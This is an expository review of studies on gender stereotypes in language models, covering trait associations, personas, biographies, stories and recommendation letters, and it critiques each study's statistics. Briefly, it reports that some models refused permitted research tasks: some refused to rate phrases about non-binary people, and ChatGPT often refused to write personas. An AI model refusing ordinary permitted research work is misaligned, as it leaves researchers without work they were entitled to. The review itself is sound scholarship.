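Some models refused to rate certain phrases. One response was that "non-binary people can have any eye shape", which is equally true of women and men. The refusals were concentrated on non-binary people and came almost entirely from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and instruction-tuned open models. After objecting, a model either stopped or gave a rating of 1. Because a 1 also means that the feature is very unlikely, these ratings could make a model appear to have an association it doesn't have.

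### Trait words in masked models

Shrestha and colleagues tested words for character and personality in seven masked language models, all trained on text from 2019 or earlier. They used sentences such as "The lady is known for her empathy". First they hid "lady" and "her" and recorded the probability that the model gave to "lady" in the first gap. Then they hid "empathy" as well and recorded the probability again. The association score is

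score = log( P("lady", with "empathy" visible) / P("lady", with "empathy" hidden) )

Dividing by the second probability corrects for a model's general preference for some gender words.

The researchers used 94 pairs of gender words, such as "father" and "mother", along with positive trait words from nine dimensions of character and personality. The table shows the difference between male and female scores in three models, each the largest in its family. Positive numbers mean that the trait words favoured men, and negative numbers women.

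| Trait dimension | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| Order | 0.69 | −0.30 | −0.41 |
| Resourcefulness | 0.86 | −0.74 | −0.24 |
| Serenity | 0.47 | −1.08 | −0.35 |
| Extroversion | 0.71 | −0.86 | −0.38 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | −0.77 | −0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | −0.77 | −0.23 |
| Emotional stability | 1.01 | −0.26 | −0.56 |
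| Openness | 0.35 | −0.61 | 0.12 |

Every dimension leaned male in BERT-large and female in RoBERTa-large. With natural logarithms, the 0.99 for empathy means that empathy words raised the probability of male words about 2.7 times as much as that of female words. The direction also differed between sizes of the same model. Empathy leaned female in the smaller BERT (−0.36), and conscientiousness leaned male in the smaller RoBERTa (0.54). Most of these effects were small, with gender explaining less than 1% of the variation in ALBERT-large and at most about 13% in RoBERTa-large.

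A model that links both empathy and resourcefulness to men doesn't match the usual communal and agentic stereotypes. Two further checks suggest that the general lean toward men has more to do with the test sentences. In BERT-large, the lean came almost entirely from the two sentence templates that lacked the word "personality". For empathy, the score was 2.49 with those two templates and 0.07 with the other four.

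When the researchers added negative traits and reversed their scores, RoBERTa-large's female lean nearly vanished in most dimensions. For extroversion, it shrank from −0.76 to −0.07. The positive and negative words could cancel out only if the negative ones also leaned female. RoBERTa-large therefore seems to have linked women with remarks about personality in general, not just with good qualities.

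ALBERT had almost no gap between women and men but the largest gap for non-binary people. Shrestha and colleagues represented non-binary people with five neopronouns, including "xe" and "ze", which scored 7.4 to 8.7 points below male and female words in the smaller ALBERT model. In a brief test, Llama 3.1 8B similarly had no significant gap between women and men but a medium to large one for neopronouns. These pronouns are rare in training text, so the scores may reflect the words' unfamiliarity more than an association with the people who use them.

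More recent models also disagree about which words are masculine or feminine. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate over 100,000 English words on 14 scales, one of which ran from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). Each model rated each word five times. The researchers then divided the variation in ratings into four parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (word × model) + random variation

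The "word" term captures what the models' ratings have in common, and the "model" term one model's tendency to give higher or lower ratings throughout. The "word × model" term captures how one model's rating of a particular word differs from the other models' ratings. For gender, this last term accounted for 34.0% of the variation, the most of any scale, compared with 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is. A word's gender rating in one model thus poorly predicts its rating in another. But the 100,000 words include far more than adjectives for people, and ratings of words like "nurturing" may be more consistent across models.

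### Networks of word associations

Rating tasks can make the researcher's purpose obvious, so a model may refuse or answer cautiously. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, instead used data from a task that doesn't mention gender stereotypes. People had given the first three words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 cue words, and Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had done the same. Each cue was repeated 100 times for people and 100 times for each model.

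The researchers turned each set of answers into a network, linking each cue to its answers and weighting each link by the number of times that answer occurred. They then activated a gender word and let the activation spread. If "woman" starts with 100 units and has links of weight 30 to "mother" and 10 to "strong", it keeps 50 units and passes 37.5 to "mother" and 12.5 to "strong". Every word then does the same for a fixed number of rounds. The amount that reaches "compassionate" measures how closely the network connects it to "woman", even if neither word was ever an answer to the other.

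The test used 25 stereotypically feminine adjectives, such as "nurturing" and "submissive", and 25 masculine ones, such as "assertive" and "reckless". Activation started from five pairs of gender words, including "woman" and "man". All four networks showed the stereotypes, with the strongest effects in the human network and the weakest in Mistral's. Feminine and masculine stereotypes were about equally strong in the human network. The masculine ones were stronger in Llama 3, and the feminine ones in Mistral and Haiku. Some words went against the stereotype. Haiku's network, for example, linked "courageous" much more closely to "female" than to "male".

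In the human network, the paths from "feminine" to "forceful" contained more negative words than positive ones, while the paths from "masculine" to "compassionate" contained more positive words. This fits the idea that people judge a forceful woman more harshly than a compassionate man.

The choice of starting word affected the results. "Masculine" led strongly to many of the masculine adjectives, but "father" did so only weakly, so some of the measured stereotype may just reflect what "masculine" means. The networks also differed in size: Haiku's had 64,599 links, people's had 317,344 and Llama 3's had 546,866. Abramski and colleagues corrected for how central each word was, but differences in density could still affect how far activation travels. The ranking of people and models is therefore less certain than the finding that all four networks contain the stereotypes.

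### Abstract and concrete adjectives

Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan used the same association data to study gender and abstraction. They gave each answer a gender score by comparing its embedding with the average difference between male and female words, such as "man" and "woman". The more abstract the cue, the more masculine the answers tended to be. The average correlation between concreteness and masculinity was −0.18 for people, −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral. Llama 3 therefore had the strongest link, whereas people had the strongest trait stereotypes in the network study.

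In the embeddings of the 12 models, this link was much weaker for single words (average correlation −0.085) than for phrases (−0.252). Most trait terms are single words, and a correlation of −0.085 explains less than 1% of the variation in their scores.

The pattern varies by part of speech. Verbs and adverbs were abstract and leaned male, while nouns for physical things were concrete and leaned female. Adjectives were also abstract, but on average they did not lean male. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan link the result for verbs and adverbs to the stereotype that men act. If they are right, a study that counts only adjectives will miss some of the language that presents men as agentic.

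Among adjectives, however, the more abstract ones leaned more male, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.22 in the three models examined word by word. Abstract words at the male end included "heinous" and "unforgivable", and concrete words at the female end included "blonde" and "pregnant". This is compatible with adjectives as a class having no male lean, because words for moral judgement can lean male while words for appearance lean female.

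### Accurate about usage or biased

A model that links "an hourglass figure" to women correctly reflects how people use the phrase. GAPA tests models on what someone would be likely to say, so a perfect score would show that a model can predict Americans' associations, not that it endorses them. GPT-OSS-20B's low score doesn't make it fair, either. A system that describes photographs without stating a gender could still suggest one if it can't identify which phrases readers will take as a hint.

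Accuracy is harder to define for traits because a model could match how people write, what readers assume or what people are like, and these can conflict. In questionnaires, women on average rate themselves as more agreeable and less emotionally stable than men do. RoBERTa-large matches the difference in agreeableness, while BERT-large reverses it but matches the direction of the difference in emotional stability. Even a correct average doesn't show whether a particular woman is agreeable, so a model that calls her agreeable based only on her gender is stereotyping her.

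In GAPA, models gave less extreme ratings than people did, and in the network study, models showed weaker stereotypes than people. Neither result suggests that models exaggerate human associations when they respond to isolated words. But Llama 2 overused "anger" and "sadness" when it had to answer as a man or a woman, so models may still exaggerate in other tasks.

### From associations to descriptions

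The link between these tests and a model's writing is uncertain. Abramski and colleagues cite several studies in which bias in a model's internal representations did not reliably match bias in its applications. They expect tests based on a model's answers to do better, and cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues in which models sorted words such as "home" and "career" between names like "Julia" and "Ben". But they say it is still unclear how well free associations predict behaviour in areas such as recruitment and health care. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the differences between models persist when words appear in context.

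An association alone can't predict how a model will describe someone, because it doesn't show how often the model uses the word. In the invented counts for "petite", the word pointed to a woman 95% of the time, but the model used it for only one woman in 50.

Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict their human ratings, and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with ratings of phrases it had not seen in training. They then applied it to physical descriptions from 100 works of fiction published before 1923, after removing gendered pronouns. Phrases about male characters scored as more associated with men, and phrases about female characters as more associated with women. Male authors gave their male characters slightly less feminine features than female authors did (4.06 against 4.22). Present-day readers' associations thus partly match how older novelists described women and men. Applying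 the same predictor to biographies and stories would test whether they also match descriptions by language models.

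## Personas, biographies and stories

Free descriptions show how often a model uses each trait word, which association tests can't measure. Cheng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write descriptions of imaginary people, which they call personas, and compared the vocabulary across groups. Mickel and colleagues later adapted the method to prompts that don't mention gender.

### Personas of people with a stated gender

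Cheng and colleagues combined three genders with five ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) to make 15 groups, such as Latina women and White men. They wrote six prompts and ran each 15 times per group with each of the two models, which gave 2,700 personas. The simplest prompt followed the pattern "Describe an Asian woman". The longest instructed the model to write as an Asian woman and convince readers of that identity without stating it.

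In one of GPT-4's personas, an Asian woman has a "petite frame" that lets her "move gracefully through life without drawing unnecessary attention". In another, a White man has pale skin that sometimes reddens when he is careless with sunscreen. The table lists some adjectives that distinguished each gender, with all ethnic groups combined.

| Group | On both models' lists | Only on GPT-3.5's list | Only on GPT-4's list |
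|---|---|---|---|
| Women | delicate, petite, graceful, beautiful, modest, resilient | independent, capable, passionate, vibrant | elegant, slender, stunning, radiant |
| Men | tall, muscular, athletic, broad, angular | friendly, easygoing | strong, chiseled, distinguished, sturdy |
| Non-binary people | androgynous, unique, authentic, fluid, eclectic | creative, accepting, comfortable | beautiful, colorful, harmonious |

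The lists also contain nouns, such as "grace" and "figure" for women and "jawline", "beard" and "sports" for men. GPT-4 described both women and men largely by their bodies, but with different physical words. In the books that Hoyle and colleagues studied, by contrast, positive adjectives for men were more often about behaviour. The prompts may explain GPT-4's focus on looks, since they specified only a person's gender and ethnicity, which left little else to describe.

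The non-binary lists consist mostly of words about gender. The 20 top words that Cheng and colleagues highlight include "identity", "norms", "expectations", "pronouns" and "societal", and only "person" and "this" have no obvious link to gender. A reader would learn very little about these people except that they are non-binary.

Combining ethnic groups can mislead, because a word may reach the women's list through one group alone. "Hijab" is an obvious case, and "petite" may owe much to the personas of Asian women. The separate lists for women of colour show more specific patterns in GPT-4's personas:

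- Asian women: "petite", "delicate", "silky"
- Black women: "beautiful", "natural", "strength", "resilience"
- Latina women: "vibrant", "curvaceous", "rhythm"
- Middle Eastern women: "modest", "colorful", "flowing"

GPT-3.5's shorter lists included "petite" for Asian women, "resilient" for Black women, "vibrant" for Latina women and "modest" for Middle Eastern women. Cheng and colleagues link the words for Asian women to Western films and television that present these women as exotic and submissive, and the words for Latina women to tropicalism, a media trope of bright colours, rhythmic music and sexualised bodies.

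### How favourable words can stereotype

Most of these words are compliments. VADER, a program that scores the sentiment of a text from −1 to 1, gave GPT-4's personas an average of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93. Cheng and colleagues argue that flattering descriptions can still stereotype people. They can reduce a varied group to a few expected traits, and some of the flattering traits have drawbacks.

Cheng and colleagues' main example is resilience. The words "resilient" and "resilience" appeared mostly in personas of Black women and other women of colour. If people expect Black women to withstand hardship, they may see less need to remove it. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. But that research is about people who live with the ideal, and nobody tested whether reading the personas strengthens it.

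The claim that models reduce a group to a few traits is easier to test, because researchers can measure how much descriptions of the same group vary. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) did this with a small version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model wrote stories about women and men with a given job and level of education, and the researchers used embeddings to measure how much the stories in each set differed in content. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied, by 0.23 standard deviations. After each of the three later training stages, stories about men were 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied than in the base model. Stories about women were 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first of these stages and showed no significant increase after the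 other two, so they ended up less varied than stories about men. This supports the claim, but only for one model.

"Independent" poses a different problem because it contradicts the stereotype of women as dependent. It was among the words that distinguished women in GPT-3.5's personas, and it was on the women's list for ChatGPT but not for GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the word appears because of OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias. They argue that it could still do harm, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect speakers to mention only what is relevant. If descriptions mention independence only when the person is a woman, readers may infer that independence is unusual in women.

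Reporting bias could produce the same pattern without any effort by OpenAI. Human writers may call women "independent" more often because they take a man's independence for granted, and a model would learn the habit from their text. Cheng and colleagues also write that descriptions of men lack the word, but its place on the list shows only that it was significantly more common in descriptions of women.

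Whatever its origin, the word "independent" can distort the results of studies that use agentic word lists. A model that praised independence only in women would seem to go against the stereotype, even if readers took the praise to mean that independence in women is surprising.

### The effect of naming the group

Every prompt in Cheng and colleagues' main analysis named a gender and an ethnicity. This probably brings out more stereotypes than a request to describe an engineer or a neighbour would, because the prompt gives the model no other information about the person. The longest prompt practically requires stereotypes, since a writer can hardly suggest "Asian woman" to strangers without cues they will recognise. The researchers found no significant difference in the top words between prompts, but 15 personas per prompt and group is a small sample for detecting one.

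ChatGPT often refused the task. For four of the six prompts, 67% to 100% of its answers contained the phrase "language model", for example in a statement that a language model cannot describe people by their race. The other two prompts never led to this response, and Cheng and colleagues found much the same patterns in the personas from those prompts as in GPT-4's.

The explicit labels help separate the effect of gender from the effect of mentioning it. Human writers often leave a man's gender unstated, so comparing ordinary texts would mix the two effects. The prompts here labelled men and women equally clearly, and the personas still differed.

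Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' texts with ones that Black and White Americans had written in an earlier study, in response to the longest prompt. The people's texts contained fewer words from lists of stereotypes about Black and White people than the models' did. Because the lists cover race rather than gender, the comparison can't show whether the models stereotype gender more than people do.

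### When the model chooses the gender

Users often ask for a character or biography without specifying a gender. Mickel and colleagues studied such requests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They chose 63 occupations and used two prompts that left gender unspecified, one for a persona and one for a biography. For comparison, they ran versions that specified a woman, a man or a non-binary person.

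They then assigned a gender to each text by counting words. They classed a text as about a woman if words such as "she", "her" and "Ms." outnumbered words such as "he", "his" and "Mr.", and as about a man if the reverse was true. A text counted as non-binary if it contained a term such as "non-binary" or "they/them" and had more neutral pronouns than gendered words. The method was right more than 99.6% of the time on texts whose prompt had specified a gender.

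The researchers discarded the gender-unspecified texts that could not be classified, which made up about 20% of GPT-3.5's, 6% of GPT-4o-mini's and 2% of Llama's. Some of these texts may have contained no gendered words, in which case the analysis left out the descriptions in which gender mattered least.

All three models wrote about women more often than men on average, and in most occupations the share of women was higher than among US workers in the same job. But manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter stayed overwhelmingly male. GPT-4o-mini and Llama chose women more often than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 and Llama never produced a non-binary person, and GPT-4o-mini produced none for 35 of the 63 occupations.

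The published standard errors for these shares, all below 0.3 percentage points, are too small. They match the standard deviation divided by 200, the number of texts per occupation, but the divisor should be the square root of 200. The corrected standard error for a share near 50% is about 3.5 points. The figures for single occupations are therefore less precise than published, but the correction doesn't undermine a pattern that covers most occupations.

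Stories show the same excess of women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a character in one of 106 occupations, 75 times for each. They inferred the character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five.

The order of the occupations was nevertheless stereotypical. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs from most female to most male and compared the ranking with US employment data and with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. In all ten models, the ranking was closer to people's ratings than to employment data. Tau was 0.64 for ratings and 0.54 for employment data with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.57 and 0.54 with GPT-4o. A model can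 thus write stories with many female lawyers and still make lawyers male more often than nurses.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the excess of women comes from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, partly because GPT-2 XL, a base model from 2019, chose men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training text. Gadhia and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing versions of one model. The odds that OLMo 3 chose a woman were 3.14 times as high after all its training as in the base model, which would raise a 50% chance to 76%. But even the base model chose women more often than US employment would predict in nearly all of 84 occupations, so later training can't be the whole explanation.

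### Comparing the descriptions

To find out whether the women and men in gender-unspecified texts were described differently, Mickel and colleagues developed the Subset Representational Bias Score. It compares these texts with ones whose prompts specified a gender, in five steps:

1. For each occupation, generate gender-unspecified texts until there are at least 100 about women and 100 about men for each prompt.
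2. Use Calibrated Marked Words to find the words that distinguish the women's texts from the men's, and the reverse.
3. Do the same for texts whose prompts specified a gender. These words form two reference lists, one for women and one for men.
4. Remove the pronouns and turn each remaining word into an embedding. For each word from step 2, find the distance to the closest word on each reference list, then average these distances for each list.
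5. Subtract the average distance to the men's reference list from the average distance to the women's.

For a list of words *C* and a reference list *T*, the average distance is

CH(*C*, *T*) = (1/|*C*|) × Σ min *d*(*c*, *t*)

The sum runs over the words *c* in *C*, |*C*| is the number of those words, and the minimum is the distance *d* from *c* to the closest word *t* in *T*. The score is then

score(*C*) = CH(*C*, *T*(women)) − CH(*C*, *T*(men))

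A negative score means that the words are closer to the women's reference list, and a positive score that they are closer to the men's. Suppose a model's texts about female engineers have just two distinguishing words, with these invented distances:

| Word | Distance to closest word on the women's list | Distance to closest word on the men's list |
|---|---|---|
| empowered | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| young | 0.6 | 0.7 |
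| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The score is 0.5 − 0.7, or −0.2. If gender did not affect the descriptions, the words used to describe women and men would have similar scores.

The biographies of women and men differed in every occupation tested. Scores were negative for women and positive for men in all three models, and the average difference was far too large to be due to chance (*p* below 10⁻¹⁵ for each). The text therefore varied with gender beyond the choice of "he" or "she".

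The result covers fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations, because Mickel and colleagues included only those where each gender appeared in at least 10% of the texts. They excluded non-binary people because there were too few. Before calculating the score, they removed pronouns from the lists but left in first names and words such as "female". A woman's name that appears on both women's lists counts as a perfect match, so part of the difference may reflect names rather than character.

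The printed pseudocode also divides the running total by the number of words at every step instead of once at the end, which would give nearly all the weight to the last word on the list. If the software does the same, the scores aren't averages.

Mickel and colleagues also report that the gap grew from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini. The evidence for this is much weaker, with *p*-values of 0.034 for women and 0.037 for men. Neither would pass a Bonferroni correction for two tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.025. The two models also had different sets of eligible occupations, and this difference could account for some of the increase.

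The model generated each person's gender itself, so other features may have varied with gender. A biography that starts with a young doctor from an immigrant family might be more likely to continue with "she", and the words about youth and immigration would then appear on the women's list. Gadhia and colleagues make this point about their own data and describe their results as associations. Users who read the biographies see the same pattern either way, but it doesn't prove that gender caused the choice of words.

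Gadhia and colleagues found hardly any gender difference in sentiment when OLMo 3 chose the gender. This doesn't necessarily contradict the word lists, because "empathetic" and "athletic" are both favourable. They didn't compare trait words, so OLMo 3 may still describe women and men more similarly than the other three models do.

### From word clusters to harm

Mickel and colleagues next grouped the distinguishing words from the gender-unspecified texts into 1,500 clusters by meaning. In 1,346 of them, the words were at least 50% more prevalent for one gender. This figure means little, because every word had already passed a test for a gender difference.

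The 30 clusters that also appeared in at least three occupations for each model are more informative. Most were more common for women, including clusters about empathy, passion, inspiration, awards, advocacy, diversity and yoga. A cluster with "sports" and "basketball" was more common for men.

Mickel and colleagues conclude that many of these differences are harmful. They argue that words such as "advocate" and "diversity" suggest that women are responsible for making workplaces fairer. In their view, words such as "inspire" and "prestigious" support the belief that success depends on individual effort, and this belief hides the obstacles women face. They also cite research in which describing women as passionate disadvantaged them at work.

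The evidence is strongest for markedness. One cluster contained "woman" and "female", and no equivalent cluster for men met the criteria. The word lists for software engineers, which combine texts with and without a specified gender, also support it. In these biographies, gender is often part of the story of a woman's career but rarely of a man's. GPT-4o-mini's words for women included "male-dominated", "barriers", "stereotypes" and "imposter", while those for men included "gaming", "cycling" and "fitness".

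The inference from praise to harm is weaker. GPT-4o-mini's list for female software engineers also includes "award", "pioneering", "leadership" and "PhD", while its list for men includes "collaboration" and "nurturing". A count of agentic and communal words might show the women as more accomplished. If the award words had appeared on the men's list instead, researchers would probably have called that a bias against women. A claim that either result is harmful therefore needs evidence beyond the words themselves.

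Llama 3.1's biography of a fictional engineer, John Thompson, describes him as "a passionate advocate for STEM education", a phrase containing two of the words that were more typical of women. The clusters measure how often a topic comes up, but not whether a text presents advocacy as an achievement, a duty or a hobby.

An experiment could test the claim directly by having some participants read biographies with the usual gender pattern and others read versions with the words swapped. All of them would then judge the person's competence or decide who should run a diversity programme. Madera and colleagues did something similar for letters. The clusters show that the models describe women and men differently, in ways that resemble known stereotypes, but without such evidence the size of any harm is unknown.

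### Stories

Stories add plots and settings, so a model can also express a stereotype through what characters do. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) summarises an early result by Lucy and Bamman, who found that GPT-3's stories described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, backed a larger investigation, *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), by IRCAI, an artificial intelligence research centre that works under UNESCO's auspices. The investigation covered GPT-2, ChatGPT and Llama 2, all now old, according to the UK National Commission for UNESCO. In one part, researchers asked models to write a story about people of different genders, sexualities and cultural backgrounds.

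Workplace Insight (2024) reported the words that dominated Llama 2's stories:

| Stories about boys and men | Stories about women |
|---|---|
| treasure, woods, sea, adventurous, decided, found | garden, love, felt, gentle, hair, husband |

Only "adventurous" and "gentle" are trait words. The other words show the contrast through places (the sea or the garden) and verbs ("decided" and "found" or "felt"), which a study of adjectives would miss. Women also appeared in domestic roles four times as often as men in the stories. According to Workplace Insight, the open models tended to cast men as engineers, teachers and doctors, and often cast women as servants, cooks or prostitutes.

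These results are hard to compare with later ones. The fourfold ratio could mean 40% against 10% or 4% against 1%. *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (2024), a study of bias in descriptions and stories, mentions that the UNESCO report presents words as word clouds. A word cloud shows which words are frequent in one set of texts, but not whether they are significantly rarer in another.

Cheng and colleagues did test for significance in a smaller set of stories, 30 for each of their 15 groups. "Independent", "career" and "dreams" distinguished stories about women, and "acceptance", "belonging" and "judgement" distinguished those about non-binary people. In one example, a White man called Jack saves up to travel the world. In another, a Black woman called Delilah Washington wins a promotion despite her colleagues' prejudice. Both stories end well, but Jack faces no such prejudice. Ostrow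 and Lopez later found a similar emphasis on hardship in stories about non-binary characters.

The largest recent study is Muthukumarana and colleagues' study of bedtime stories. They measured narrower categories as well as the overall difference in agentic and communal words. Compared with stories for daughters, stories for sons had 18.9% more words for assertiveness, 13.0% more for ability and 14.4% fewer for sociability. Words for morality differed by only 1.7%, so combining morality and sociability in a single "warmth" lexicon would have understated the gap.

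The storyteller's gender made little difference to agentic and communal words overall, but it did affect words for sociability. These were 11% less common for sons when the prompt came from a female relative, such as a mother or aunt, and 18% less common when it came from a male relative.

Models reached a similar imbalance in different ways. GPT-4.1 mainly used fewer communal words for sons, while Gemma 3 12B mainly used more agentic ones. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore also compared the ratio of agentic to communal words. Overall, this ratio was 16.3% higher in stories for sons, and the estimated ratio was higher for sons in all 15 models with enough stories to analyse. The gap was smallest in Mistral 7B, at about 2.5%, which could be due to chance. It was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 50%, even though it was one of the newest models studied.

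These ratios measure vocabulary, and the study's human readers agreed only weakly with its counts of agentic words. The researchers also had a language model judge the same pairs of stories, but its ratings matched the readers' poorly (kappa between 0.18 and 0.36). Establishing whether the sons' stories have bolder characters therefore still requires human readers.

None of these persona and story studies covers the newest models. Bolzoni and Capraro tested the more recent GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but they had the models guess a writer's gender from a phrase, which doesn't show how the models would describe a woman or a man.

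## Recommendation letters

Employers, universities and prize committees use recommendation letters to choose between people, so a trait word in a letter can have consequences that it wouldn't have in a story. Psychologists and linguists compared letters for women and men long before chatbots existed. Researchers who study machine-written letters took their categories, and in one case nearly whole word lists, from this older work.

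### Letters by human writers

Trix and Psenka (2003), in *Exploring the color of glass*, analysed 312 letters for people hired by an American medical school between 1992 and 1995. Men wrote 85% of them. The 89 letters for women averaged 227 words, and the 222 for men averaged 253. (The remaining letter recommended a couple.) Letters for women more often contained doubt-raisers, such as faint praise, hedges or irrelevant remarks. "Her teaching" was a typical phrase in letters for women, and "his research" in letters for men.

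Leung, Sagar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*, repeat some of the word counts:

| Wording | Letters for women | Letters for men |
|---|---|---|
| "successful" | 3% | 7% |
| "accomplishment" or "achievement" | 3% | 13% |
| "compassionate", or relates well to patients and staff | 16% | 4% |

Three per cent of 89 letters is about three letters, so the gap for "successful" could easily be chance. The gap for compassion is much harder to explain by chance. But the school could release letters only for the people it hired, so we can't tell from the study whether the wording affected who was hired.

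Men may also have had more achievements to mention. Madera and colleagues tried to rule this out with 624 letters for 194 applicants to a psychology department. They adjusted for publications, honours, teaching experience and years of training, and accounted for each applicant having about three letters. Communal adjectives were still more common for women and agentic adjectives more common for men, by similar amounts. A broader index of words for achievement, movement and thought showed no gender difference. The agentic gap therefore came from a list of about ten adjectives, such as "ambitious" and "confident", which made up 0.81% of the words in an average letter.

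Madera and colleagues acknowledge that these data can't show why the wording differed. The women may have behaved more warmly, or the writers may have thought they did because of a stereotype. The writers may also have found men and women equally warm but felt more comfortable saying so about women.

Later studies of letters written by people point to differences in emphasis, though not always the same ones. *Gender Differences in Reference Letters* (Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda, 2023) examined 12,000 letters for more than 3,700 economists seeking academic jobs. Letter writers used "grindstone" words, which stress effort, more often for women.

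In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to predict applicants' gender from 8,992 letters for an American anaesthesiology residency. They first masked the names and changed explicitly male words to their female counterparts. The most accurate model, DistilBERT, was right 63.3% of the time.

Because 69% of the letters were for men, a program that always answered "male" would have been right more often than DistilBERT, whose performance Alexander and colleagues describe as well above chance. A fairer measure is the average of the success rates for the two genders. DistilBERT correctly classified 40% of the letters for women and 74% of those for men, which averages 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The wording therefore gives only a little information about gender.

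Words that made a guess of "female" more likely included "delightful", "wonderful" and "humanitarian". Those that made a guess of "male" more likely included "humble", "respectful", "military" and "combat". The military words probably describe the applicants' careers, and neither "humble" nor "respectful" is agentic.

The researchers then masked the most revealing words and retrained the models. In one version of this test, Llama 2's macro F1, a score that gives both genders equal weight, fell from 0.561 to 0.408, while its accuracy rose from 61% to 69%. A program that always answered "male" would also get a macro F1 of 0.408 and an accuracy of 69%. The drop therefore suggests that the retraining failed, so it doesn't show that the masked words had revealed gender. DistilBERT's macro F1 fell only from 0.577 to 0.55.

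### How readers respond to communal wording

In their second study, Madera and colleagues tested whether the wording was related to how hireable candidates seemed. Six psychology professors rated applicants, each from a single letter. Each professor read 100 letters that no other rater saw and 25 that all six read. The researchers had removed names and replaced pronouns with forms such as "he/she", so the raters had no explicit sign of gender.

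Letters with more communal language received worse ratings, according to the abstract by Madera and colleagues. The researchers also predicted that agentic language would improve ratings, but the abstract reports no such benefit. *Recommendation letters could cost women jobs, promotions* (2010), a news report on the research, suggested that these differences may be keeping women from getting jobs.

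The communal words may have lowered the professors' ratings, but the study doesn't establish this, because the professors read real letters that also differed in many other ways. A writer with little to say about a candidate's research may write about kindness instead, and the lack of comments on research could then explain the low rating. Trix and Psenka cite an older study of college recommendations in which "polite, quiet, gentle, friendly, and cooperative" took the place of comments on a student's academic work. To isolate the effect of the words, researchers would have to add them to some copies of a letter and leave the other copies unchanged.

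*Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* also studied doubt-raisers, combining an analysis of 624 letters, apparently the same set, with evaluations by 305 university professors. Leung and colleagues report that both male and female writers used doubt-raisers more often for women. A phrase such as "now that she has chosen" contains no communal or agentic adjective, so the usual trait lists would miss it.

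The effect of communal words probably also depends on the job. Madera's raters were choosing a psychology professor for a research university, and a hospital might reasonably prefer the letters they marked down. Leung and colleagues argue that every doctor should ideally be caring, and that reducing bias should not mean calling women "caring" less often.

### ChatGPT's letters from minimal prompts

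Language models let researchers hold a candidate's record constant. Wan and colleagues began with prompts that contained almost no record. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write 120 letters, one for Kelly, described as female, and one for Joseph, described as male, for every combination of five ages and 12 occupations.

The researchers compared the odds of their nine word categories in the two sets of letters. An odds ratio above 1 means the category was more common in the letters for Joseph.

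| Category | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

Every ratio leans in the stereotypical direction except the one for the Professional category, which showed no difference. But most are close to 1, and Wan and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The Agentic and Communal lists closely match the ones Madera's team used on human letters, where agentic words made up 0.81% of the text. At that rate, each candidate's 60 letters would contain about 150 agentic words if they averaged 300 words. An odds ratio of 1.18 would then be only about 1.4 standard errors from 1, which is well within the range of chance. Because there was only one name per gender, the differences could also come from the names rather than from gender.

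### Letters from biographies

The larger test is much stronger. Wan and colleagues took Wikipedia paragraphs about people's lives and careers and made male and female versions of each by changing the names and pronouns. They told ChatGPT and Alpaca to act as a prestigious member of the person's profession and write a recommendation letter. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters, half of them for women. Alpaca failed on about 30% of the prompts and produced 4,228.

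Classifiers labelled each sentence as agentic or communal, positive or negative, and formal or informal. The table compares the average share of each kind of sentence in letters for men and women. The last column gives the gap in standard deviations, calculated from the *t* values assuming that Alpaca's letters were also split evenly between men and women.

| Model and type of sentence | *t* (positive = more for men) | *p* | Gap |
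|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, agentic | 10.47 | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT, positive | 5.93 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT, formal | 1.48 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Alpaca, agentic | 8.42 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.26 |
| Alpaca, positive | 1.47 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Alpaca, formal | 3.04 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

Wan and colleagues report significant differences on all three measures for both models. However, they used a threshold of 0.1, and two of the six results would not be significant at the usual 0.05. Their tests were also one-sided, testing only for differences in favour of men. Two-sided tests would give *p*-values of about 0.14 for those two results. The difference in agentic language is much clearer and is similar in both models.

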